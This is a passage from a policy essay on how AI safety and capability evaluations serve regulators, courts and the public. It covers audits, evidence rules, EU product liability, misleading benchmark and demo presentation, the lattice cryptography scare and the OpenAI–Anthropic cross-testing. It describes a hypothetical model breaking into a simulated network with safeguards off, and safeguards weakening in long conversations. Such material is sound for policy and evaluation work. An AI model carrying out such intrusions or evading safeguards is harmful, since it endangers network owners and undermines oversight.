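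Cost is a weak objection for companies of this size. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, which is at most 0.12 percent of revenue for any company that Illinois requires to have one. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of running the system. Specialists' time is scarcer than money, and the same few people may have to answer several governments under what Levi and colleagues call an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. The states have reduced this burden a little. A system card with the required information counts as the public report, and all three laws let officials accept an equally strict federal system for reporting incidents.

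Leaks are a more serious worry, since an attacker could steal sensitive test details from a government office. The state laws exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests, but that doesn't protect them from hackers. Regulators could collect less, for example by reading the most sensitive transcripts at the developer's offices, as Illinois auditors may have to. The risk of leaks is a strong reason not to give officials a copy of a model's weights, but a weak reason to withhold its test scores.

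Current laws do least to prevent box-ticking. SB 53, which an analysis for the California Assembly called "a very light-touch approach", requires summaries of risk assessments and their results but doesn't specify how detailed they must be. A developer could comply with a report that meets all 28 items in STREAM or with a few vague paragraphs. Lawmakers could require developers to report certain facts about every test, such as the version tested, the number of runs and the result that would have changed the developer's decision. This would be better than requiring particular tests, which would soon be too easy for new models. New York's office could probably require these facts without a new law.

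Regulators also risk capture, where the industry they oversee gains too much influence over them. Few people have the necessary expertise, and they change jobs often. Of those who worked on the Carnegie study, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, Dean Ball is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen is at the California office that receives reports under SB 53. Illinois lawmakers amended the audit rules to address concerns from Anthropic and others, according to My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

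Some of this influence is reasonable. Anthropic has good reason to care how auditors protect its secrets, and the Carnegie study discloses the job changes. A state could limit the industry's influence by choosing the auditors itself, perhaps at random from a register like California's, and paying them from the fees it already collects. Voluntary reporting is more vulnerable to capture, because a developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can stop inviting that evaluator.

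## How can evaluation results be used and challenged in court?

Courts use test results more narrowly than regulators do, to settle disputed facts in a lawsuit. Those facts will mostly concern what the developer knew, what the model could do, or whether a public statement about the model was false.

Suppose again that attackers used GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a company in late November 2026, and that the company sued OpenAI. To show what OpenAI knew, the company might produce an internal email in which a tester warned a manager that the model had broken into a practice network. The email could support the company's case even if other experts later found faults in the test's method, because a manager who ignored a credible warning may still have been careless.

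It can be just as easy to show that a statement is false. If OpenAI had reported 12 runs of a test and its logs contained 40, the report would be wrong no matter what the test measured. But if OpenAI had claimed that the model could not break into a hardened network, disproving the claim would require showing that the model could.

A lawyer who uses a test result to show what a model could do has to convince the jury that the result is right. This is harder than showing that someone at OpenAI received the result, so scientific reliability matters most for this purpose.

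### Two cases against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that the company squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model their son used, into about a week so it could launch the model before a Google event. It also alleges that OpenAI tested the model mostly with isolated prompts, although people have long conversations with it. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death and says it tested the model thoroughly.

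If the parents prove that OpenAI rushed the tests, that is evidence of carelessness whatever the tests found. The complaint about isolated prompts is an objection to the tests themselves, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in the first message may still comply after 200 messages. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The parents can quote that against the company, but OpenAI can reply that it doesn't show what the company knew when it released GPT-4o in May 2024.

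Safety evidence played only a small part in *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Elon Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning the company's non-profit mission, and his lawyers called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, as an expert. Local News Matters reported that OpenAI tried to exclude his opinions at a March hearing, arguing that they had too little scientific support. OpenAI's lawyer objected especially to Russell's estimate of a 1 to 3 percent risk of an existential disaster each year for ten years, or about 10 to 26 percent over the decade. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said she would probably allow Russell's opinions but wanted to look again at that issue.

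When the trial began, she objected to such evidence as irrelevant. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). When Musk's lawyer said that "we could all die" because of AI, she replied that such statements wouldn't be allowed in front of the jury, as Delouya, Gold and Maruf (2026) report in *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*. Russell did tell the jury about other dangers, including those of a race to build very advanced AI. But eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* pointed out that this didn't show that OpenAI had broken a specific founding commitment. A sound evaluation wouldn't have shown that either.

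The testimony of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, was more typical of how lawyers show what a developer knew. Murati said Sam Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip review by an internal safety board, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. Her account didn't depend on a test result, but it came from only one witness, and the jury rejected Musk's suit in May, according to Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

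The case did produce a dispute over an expert's methods, but the dispute concerned damages. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, addresses a Daubert motion (a request to exclude an expert as unreliable) against Musk's damages expert.

### Getting a result in front of a jury

Before a US civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other in a process called discovery. The hacked company would ask OpenAI for transcripts, drafts of the system card, emails and any confidential reports by outside evaluators. A confidentiality agreement between OpenAI and an evaluator doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering either of them to hand over a report. Getting documents from AISI would be harder because it belongs to a foreign government.

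Federal judges have a handbook for technical disputes, Kagan, Kaye and colleagues' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (2025), which now includes Baker and Hobart's *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Baker and Hobart expect frequent disputes over how much training and test data a party has to disclose, and over when it has to update its disclosures because the AI has changed. They are skeptical of companies that refuse to show trade secrets even to the judge, because courts can already protect those secrets. A protective order might, for example, let only outside lawyers and experts read the test prompts, on a computer with no internet connection. The judge can punish anyone who leaks them.

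The company then has to authenticate each document, which means showing that it is what the company says it is. This is usually easy, because an engineer can identify a log or a technician can certify that a copy's hash matches the original's. But a genuine log can still contain false entries, as some of the Hugging Face transcripts did.

The rule against hearsay is a bigger obstacle. US courts generally exclude a statement made outside the courtroom when someone offers it as proof that its contents are true, because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. The hacked company can still use OpenAI's system card against OpenAI, because a party's own statements aren't hearsay when its opponent offers them. But OpenAI usually can't offer the same card to prove that its model was safe, and would have to call someone who can answer questions about the tests.

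AISI's report is hearsay if the company offers it to prove that the model could break into networks, although an exception for official investigations might apply. An early copy isn't hearsay if the company offers it only to show that OpenAI had received a warning. The commands that the model typed generally aren't hearsay either, because the rule covers only statements by people. In Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), the judges and lawyers who propose changes to the federal rules say the practical reason is that nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

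The company will therefore need an expert witness. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the side that calls an expert to show that four things are more likely than not: the testimony will help the jury, it is based on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable methods, and the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case. The expert may rely on AISI's report even if the report is inadmissible, as long as other experts in the field would reasonably do so. But the court might exclude an expert who merely restates what AISI wrote, so the company should look for one who can defend AISI's method and, preferably, has repeated part of it.

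### Does Zero Energy meet the Daubert factors?

Federal judges decide whether a method is reliable using a flexible list of factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a capability evaluation of a frontier model is reliable under these factors. When Baker and Hobart wrote their guide, they knew of no court that had applied the factors to AI.

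The answer for Zero Energy depends on what the expert claims. The table compares a narrow claim with the broader claim the hacked company would want to make.

| Daubert factor | GPT-6.2 Astra could break into Zero Energy with its safeguards off | The public version could break into the victim's network |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone test it? | Yes, and AISI did; failed runs would have counted against the claim | Yes in principle, with a copy of the victim's network |
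| Is there a known error rate? | Errors in scoring should be rare, because a password hash is right or wrong | No |
| Do standards control the method? | Only AISI's own procedures | No; there is also no agreed rule for how similar two networks must be |
| Have peers reviewed it? | The NCSC and SpecterOps worked on the design, but did not check the runs | No |
| Do experts accept it? | Probably, since security firms commonly practise on simulated networks | Disputed; the NCSC's Haigh warned against this kind of conclusion |

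Baker and Hobart advise judges to first identify exactly what a test measures. At Zero Energy, the result depended on the model, the software that let it run commands, the network and the scoring rule. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the model succeeded because of the misconfigured router, not its skill. The company's expert could respond by rerunning the test with the router fixed, if AISI and OpenAI cooperated.

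The missing error rate is the most serious gap in the broader claim. To measure it, testers would have to compare results on simulated networks with results on real ones, with the owners' permission. Suppose they did this for 30 companies and the simulated result was wrong for three. The error rate would be 10 percent, but with so few companies the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 3 to 26 percent. A judge might accept that as a known error rate, but a jury should still hear how uncertain it is.

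Peer review also requires more than publication. Baker and Hobart describe an algorithm that diagnosed tuberculosis from chest X-rays and seemed to outperform doctors. Outside reviewers found that it gave higher scores to images taken by portable machines. These machines are common in hospitals, where patients are more likely to be ill, so the algorithm was partly detecting the machine instead of the disease. Reviewers could not have found this from the algorithm's performance score alone. Reviewers of Zero Energy would need the transcripts to find a comparable shortcut.

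Dellefave (2026), a litigator at Holland & Knight, advises lawyers to attack AI evidence if the peer reviewers didn't see the underlying code and data. Developers could make that objection to almost any outside evaluation of their own models, since they rarely share the weights. A judge should give the objection little force when it comes from the company that refused access.

The narrow claim should probably pass, but it may not help the company much. If the expert can't connect the simulated network to the real one, the judge may exclude the result as irrelevant or confusing. Baker and Hobart also warn that jurors may give AI evidence too much weight because it looks scientific, and that arguments about the technology can turn into a "trial within a trial".

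If the court admits the result, OpenAI's lawyer will ask the expert whether the safeguards were on, whether anyone was defending the network, and whether the model would have succeeded without the router error. An honest expert would answer no to the first two questions and "I don't know" to the third. The opposing company's lawyer can then ask how often the model failed, which was never, and ask OpenAI's own witness whether OpenAI ever ran such a test with the safeguards on.

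*Raine* is in a California court, where the rules are different. In *Testing the Kelly test*, Karnow (2026), a retired judge, explains that California may require new scientific techniques to be generally accepted by the relevant scientific community. Karnow is writing about opinions that AI produces, and is concerned that the products change so quickly that it is unclear whether experts' acceptance of one version of Claude covers the next. The problem should be smaller for evaluations, because the technique is the test, which can stay the same while the models change. But it would still be hard to identify the relevant community. For Zero Energy, it could be AI evaluators or security professionals who test networks by breaking into them, and the two groups might disagree.

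### What would Rule 707 change?

Rule 702 covers expert witnesses, so a party might try to avoid it by offering an AI system's output without one. For example, a technician who knows nothing about how a facial recognition system works could read its output to the jury. Under proposed Rule 707, output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person would have to meet the same four requirements.

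The federal committee published a first version in August 2025. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" evidence was too broad a category, and National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that some feared it would cover routine material such as location data. Others worried that poorer parties couldn't afford the necessary experts. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover only "artificial intelligence". The new draft normally requires an expert, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

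The committee did not send that draft out for comment. On October 15 it heard from a panel of experts, who struggled to distinguish AI output from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. As of May, any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect, even if officials revived the project, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

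Rule 707 would not apply to most capability evidence. In a dispute over Zero Energy, the AI is being tested, and a human expert would present the result under Rule 702. Rule 707 could matter when AI is also used for the measurement. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. A party that offered such an analysis without an expert would have to show that it was reliable.

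The draft's explanatory note is useful beyond its narrow scope because it lists questions for judges that they can already ask under Rule 702: whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce or audit its output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to it.

### A language model as the expert's assistant

In August 2026, a group of authors suing over copyright asked a federal judge in California not to exclude their expert, who had used a language model to grade tests of whether an AI model had memorised their work. They argued that using a language model this way was no reason to exclude the expert and that the method easily met the standard, according to Mealey's *Authors* (2026). This is only their side, and no ruling has come to light.

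Using a language model this way shouldn't be disqualifying, because experts routinely rely on software and a person can check the model's grades against their own. Having a model write the expert's opinion is different. Karnow notes that in 2023 a New York bankruptcy court refused to admit an AI-generated report passed off as a human expert's.

But even an accurate grader can be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose that an expert tests 10,000 passages, of which the model has memorised 100, and that the grader is right 95 percent of the time on both memorised and non-memorised passages. It will correctly flag 95 memorised passages and wrongly flag 495 others, so 84 percent of the passages it flags will be mistakes. An expert who testified only that the grader was "95 percent accurate" would badly mislead the jury. A person can find these mistakes by checking all 590 flagged passages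 in a few days, and the other side should ask whether anyone did.

### Europe's new rules on product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states have to pass national laws implementing it by that date. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless.

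Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, including death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of data they don't use professionally. The hacked company in the example could not claim. An employee who lost private photos in the attack might be able to claim, but not over the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI released in November, because it came out too early for the directive to apply.

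The directive also makes it easier to get evidence and to win without complete proof.

| Article | What the claimant has to show | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 9(1) | Enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible | The company must disclose the relevant evidence it has |
| 9(6) | Good reasons for needing the evidence in a clearer form | The court can order the company to present it in an easily accessible and understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate |
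| 10(2)(a) | The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The court presumes that the product was defective |
| 10(2)(b) | The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The same |
| 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | The same |
| 10(3) | The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The court presumes that the defect caused the damage |
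| 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially for technical reasons, and a defect or causal link is likely | The court presumes the defect, the causal link or both |

A court can order disclosure only of what is necessary and proportionate, has to consider trade secrets, and can order the claimant to disclose evidence too. The company can rebut every presumption. If it withholds its test results, the court will presume a defect, but the claimant still has to prove the damage and, unless another presumption applies, that the defect caused it.

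The rule on understandable evidence could matter a great deal for frontier models, because a company could meet a duty to disclose by handing over a 73-million-token transcript from which a claimant would learn little. A court might order the company to add a plain summary of what the model tried, where it failed and which safeguards were on. The claimant should still get the raw transcript, since the company writes the summary and could leave out the worst parts.

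A company can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may limit this defence. The defence doesn't depend on what the company itself knew, so a developer can't use it if a published test would have revealed the flaw, even if the developer never ran that test.

### Does the fear of lawsuits discourage testing?

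In American negligence cases, a developer can benefit from not testing its model, because a bad result could turn up in discovery and become the plaintiff's best evidence.

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that would cause $100 million of damage. If the developer doesn't test for it, victims can prove carelessness only half the time, so the developer would pay $5 million on average. A $1 million test would certainly find the flaw, and the developer would then fix it, because knowingly releasing a flawed model would cost more.

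If the fix costs $20 million, testing costs $3 million on average (the test plus a 10 percent chance of needing the fix), so the developer will test. If the fix costs $60 million, testing costs $7 million on average, and the developer is better off not knowing. That is bad for everyone else, because the fix would still cost less than the damage.

Lawsuits discourage testing mostly when problems are expensive to fix and ignorance is a good defence. Weaker liability would not help much. If victims could never win, the developer would have no financial reason to test. But if courts treated the failure to run an obvious test as carelessness, and victims always won, the developer would expect to pay $10 million if it didn't test. It would then test in both cases. The European directive pushes in this direction, and a law requiring the test would too.

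It is hard to know how often developers avoid tests for this reason, since a decision not to test may leave no record. OpenAI and Anthropic do run and publish tests with embarrassing results. Fear of lawsuits may affect what their employees write down more than which tests they run. A tester who expects a hostile lawyer to read every email may raise a concern in a meeting instead, and the people who decide on the release may never see it in writing.

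### Protecting tests without hiding the results

Some proposals would keep test results out of court. A developer can already ask its lawyers to direct a test and then claim that legal privilege protects the report. Courts don't always accept that claim. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though outside lawyers had directed the work. Even when privilege applies, it doesn't protect the underlying facts.

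A broad new privilege for safety tests would encourage candor, but it could hide the evidence that victims need. Aviation offers a better model. Lawyers suing for damages can't use the official conclusions of the US National Transportation Safety Board, but they can use much of the factual evidence its investigators collect. A similar rule for AI could protect an evaluator's opinion about who was at fault and leave the test transcripts open to discovery.

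A safe harbour would protect developers that meet certain conditions. The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI if the developers published documents such as model cards. Publication is a weak condition if the documents can be vague. A stricter version might require the developer to run a test that outsiders had approved, report a bad result to a regulator within days and fix the problem. In return, courts could rule out punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company, while victims could still recover what they had lost.

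Courts will often need the model itself, whatever the rules on liability. Baker and Hobart point out that frequent changes make it difficult to establish how an AI system performed at a particular moment. The developer may also have deactivated the model, as OpenAI had with the main one in the Hugging Face attack. Storage costs don't justify failing to keep a copy, since a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which costs around $20 a month at ordinary cloud prices. The developer would also have to keep the safeguards, standing instructions and tools in use at the time, and could publish a hash of the whole package.

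US courts already expect companies to preserve evidence once they can foresee a lawsuit. But if electronic evidence is lost, a judge can tell the jury to presume it was unfavorable to the company only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. A fixed retention period for every released model would avoid arguments about what the company intended or foresaw. The main drawback would be security, since every stored copy is another that someone could steal.

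Federal judges can also appoint their own expert under Rule 706. Both sides can question that expert, and in most civil cases they share the cost as the judge directs. Judges have seldom used this power, but it suits cases where only one side has the model. To keep the weights on site, the expert could run tests proposed by both sides on the preserved copy at the developer's offices.

This would also help claimants who can't afford their own expert. Musk's side paid Russell $5,000 an hour, according to AP, and at that rate a 40-hour week costs $200,000. The harder problem would be finding a suitable expert with no ties to a developer.

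## How should results be explained to the public?

In court, someone can question the expert who presents a test result, but most members of the public see only a headline, a chart or a short video. Each of these formats suits different claims.

| Form | What it conveys well | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | How a model did on one fixed test | Taking it for ability in the whole subject |
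| Ranking | Which model did better on the same test | Assuming that the gaps are large, or that first place means good enough |
| Trend line | How fast models are improving | Treating the latest point as exact, or mistaking what the axis measures |
| Live demonstration | That something is possible | Taking one success for reliability |
| Expert panel's statement | What a technical result means in practice | Extending the conclusion to questions the panel didn't consider |

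### Scores, rankings and trend lines

A single score is easy to repeat without its comparison group. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers. The researcher Eric Martínez later found that this estimate matched results from a February sitting, which attracts many people who have already failed the exam. GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile among people who sat the exam in July, and at about the 48th among those who passed.

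The name of a test can also mislead. Reuel and colleagues give the example "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", but the score comes from MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the full test.

Rankings have similar problems. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena added it. A ranking also doesn't show how close the models are. On LMArena's scale, a model with a 20-point lead wins about 53 of every 100 votes against the model below it, a difference few users would notice.

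Trend lines show the pace of progress better than separate scores. The best-known example is METR's chart of time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate. In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

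METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, had a 50 percent time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. This means the model was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person that long, though the model itself may need far less time. Many readers think the figure means that the model can work alone for nearly five hours, a mistake that METR's Thomas Kwa corrected in a note in January 2026. The success rate is also easy to overlook. At 80 percent, the same model's horizon was only 27 minutes. The 95 percent confidence interval for the main estimate ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours. A chart for the public should show both horizons and the interval, even though the line then looks less impressive.

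### What a demonstration proves

People tend to believe a demonstration they have watched, but the presenter chooses what to show. In December 2023, Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to talk aloud with a person about what they were drawing and doing. Google later confirmed that staff had prompted the model with still images and written text. The model's answers were real, but many viewers thought they had seen a live conversation.

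Even an unedited demonstration may leave out the failures, since a presenter can film 50 attempts and show only the one that worked. The audience needs to know how many attempts there were, how much people helped the AI and what the successful attempt cost.

Anthropic's attack on HAWK in July 2026 came with some of this information. HAWK was a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview spent about 60 hours on the attack, with a human researcher involved. Usage cost about $100,000. The attack cut the estimated work of breaking HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anyone can generate new HAWK-256 keys and test the attack on them.

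Breaking HAWK-512 would still take about ten million years at a billion billion operations a second, even though the estimated work dropped from 2^150 basic operations to 2^108. Without those figures, someone who watched a HAWK-256 key being broken might assume that the larger versions could be broken too. Anthropic noted in its summary that the findings did not affect any system in use.

The audience also needs to know what people can do without the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work similar to the steps for making a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet. A film of one of those four would have been genuine and alarming, but it would have given no hint that the other group did just as well.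 (The models in that trial are now old, so the result says little about current ones.)

### Percentages, counts and "likely"

Psychologists have tested how people understand risks in medicine, climate science and criminal justice. Their findings probably apply to AI too, but each report's wording still needs to be tested.

In 1998, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 German doctors four problems about diagnostic tests. The doctors solved 10 percent of the problems when the information came as percentages and 46 percent when it came as counts. One problem asked how likely a woman is to have breast cancer if she tests positive in screening, with numbers much like these: 1 percent of women have the disease, the test detects 80 percent of cases, and it wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy women. The answer is about 7 percent, but many people say about 80 percent. Counts make the answer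 easier to work out. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, along with 99 healthy women, so 8 of the 107 women who test positive have cancer.

In a 2017 review of 35 studies, however, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that most people still got such problems wrong when given counts, which raised the share of correct answers from about 4 percent to 24 percent.

Counts can also make the same risk more frightening. Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient. When told the patient had a 20 percent chance of being violent, 21 percent refused. When told that 20 of every 100 similar patients would be violent, 41 percent refused. By the same logic, OpenAI's 91.5 percent refusal rate sounds safer than "85 of every 1,000 attempts got through," so a fair report would give both.

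Words alone are an unreliable way to convey probability, because people interpret them differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of their leaders, then asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and the answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. In a 2014 study, David Budescu and colleagues showed more than 10,000 people in 24 countries sentences from the UN climate panel's reports. Only about a quarter of the participants' estimates fell within the panel's official definitions of terms such as "very likely". Printing the numerical range beside the words raised this to about 40 percent.

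The "perhaps likely" in Peter Haigh's warning about British company networks has the same problem. "Likely" means roughly 55 to 75 percent on the British government's scale for intelligence assessments but at least 66 percent on the climate panel's, so a number in brackets would have made the warning clearer.

Writers sometimes leave out ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal warning reduced it more.

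Much of the evidence on how to explain AI test results concerns what readers ask for. In early 2026, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and people who work on policy about which details they needed. The interviews helped in designing a website for officials, but they don't show whether officials draw the right conclusions from the site. A developer could test that cheaply by showing each of two versions of a summary to about 390 people and asking what the result means. That is enough people to detect a rise in correct answers from 50 to 60 percent.

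### The lattice cryptography scare

In November 2026, a theoretical result about encryption caused a panic before anyone had published it. Lattice cryptography protects data with mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use it to resist attacks by future quantum computers. About 70 percent of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare already relies on ML-KEM, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

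On November 16, Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers results from an unreleased Claude model. The company published nothing for two weeks, and rumors spread. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, notes that Nature ran a story on November 26 about a potentially devastating breakthrough. Three days later Steve Weis, the Anthropic researcher who had factored RSA-896, posted a link to an unfamiliar panel's website, that of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that Weis then had to explain that the post was not an announcement.

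The same day, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the paper's title without adding a random number to protect it. By the next morning someone had worked out the title, according to thezvi. Elon Musk wrote that he had heard a lab had cracked 2048-bit RSA, which protects much of online banking. Metz writes in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Anthropic's share price rose 15 percent amid the rumors.

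Anthropic released four papers on the evening of November 30. One describes a quantum attack on the kind of problem behind the two standards, and the other three support the security of lattice methods. Anthropic wrote that the attack was "asymptotically faster" than earlier ones but slower at real key sizes. Both can be true, because which attack is faster can depend on the key size. Suppose, with invented formulas, that an old attack on a key of size *n* takes 2^*n* steps and a new one takes 2^(3(log₂ *n*)²). At size 64, the old attack takes 2^64 steps and the new one takes 2^108. At size 1,024, the old one takes 2^1,024 and the new one takes only 2^300. The real standards are like the size 64 case, where the new attack is slower.

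CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same evening, is a good model for an expert statement because other specialists can dispute it. It names the smallest versions of both standards and estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking them. It discloses that the panel used AI models to help with the estimate. It also warns that researchers will probably improve the attack, and that nobody knows whether this will ever threaten real systems.

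Some of the evidence was weaker. A computer had checked the proofs, but only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers, as Martin points out. Anthropic reported finding no better attack for ordinary computers, but readers couldn't tell how hard it had tried. CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they attempt, what withstands those attempts and how much effort they put in.

The headlines differed more than the facts. CyberScoop's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) was followed by the words "not a reason to worry". The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quoted a cryptocurrency executive. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) explained clearly that the attack was impractical, but wrote that it would need 2^1000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. The panel's figure was for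 operations, which measure the work a machine does rather than its size. It is also safer to write "a number with 302 digits", because copying 2^1000 as plain text can turn it into 21000, and a machine with 21,000 qubits sounds like something engineers might build.

### Two discoveries in one week

On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". This confused many readers, who had just learned that Anthropic's discovery affected nothing in use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, cleared up the confusion the next day by confirming that there was a second discovery, unrelated to the lattice papers. He did this without naming the affected algorithms, so the US agencies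 could probably have said the same a day earlier.

Their joint statement was also confusingly worded. It reported no "immediate and widespread threat", which could mean no immediate threat or an immediate but narrow one. The same day, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The two messages are compatible because changing encryption takes years and, as Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* explains, attackers can store encrypted data now and read it later. NIST also reaffirmed its confidence in the new standards and promised a faster timetable, but gave no dates.

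OpenAI and Anthropic then disclosed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography "in recent months". Anthropic's reassurance on November 30 was therefore true of the four papers but probably not of everything it had found. thezvi criticises people who concluded from the harmless papers that nothing else was going on. Anthropic could have written that its reassurance covered only those papers. A company that always includes such a sentence can do so without revealing that it is withholding something.

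The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle", and that Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne saw little reason for such long secrecy. They have a point about the lattice papers. Outside experts needed time to review them, but Anthropic could have announced the release's date and subject once rumors began. Given the other discovery, it would have been harder for Anthropic to honestly make a broad promise that deployed encryption was safe.

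The public can check very little about that discovery. Whitehouse called it new and valid, and the companies have good reason to withhold their methods. But people can see how insiders behave. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to new encryption by mid-2027, instead of several years from now. Moving takes money and effort, so their plans are better evidence than Whitehouse's assessment alone, though they don't show how serious the weakness is.

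### A statement for a lay reader

AISI could describe its Zero Energy result to the public like this. AISI would have to complete the sentence in brackets.

> In November 2026 we tested whether an AI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, could break into the computer network of a made-up company. It succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help. A typical attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168 in computing. An older model failed every time. [How skilled people did on the same network, or that nobody has tried.] Some things made the test easier than a real attack. We used a version of the model without its protections against misuse, nobody was guarding the network, and a mistake in our set-up gave the model a shortcut. We don't know how often the version on sale could break into a real company. We recommend that businesses install security updates within hours and that people turn on automatic updates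 at home.

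## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models?

A rival developer can run its own tests, which most readers of a test result can't do. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings on August 27. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives Anthropic's results, and a parallel report (OpenAI, 2025) gives OpenAI's.

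Newer models have long since replaced all six that were tested, so the scores don't describe current models. Most of the tests also measured how the models behave rather than what they are able to do. The exercise is therefore better evidence about whether competitors can usefully test each other than about the models' dangerous abilities.

### The arrangement

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company chose its own tests and ran them on its own models for comparison. Each accessed the other's models through the API, the interface that outside programmers pay to use, so neither had to hand over weights.

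Each company relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked the other's tests, but the models kept their trained-in tendency to refuse. The results don't show what an attacker could do with a version trained not to refuse. They also don't show how ChatGPT or the Claude app would have responded, because those products had extra instructions and filters.

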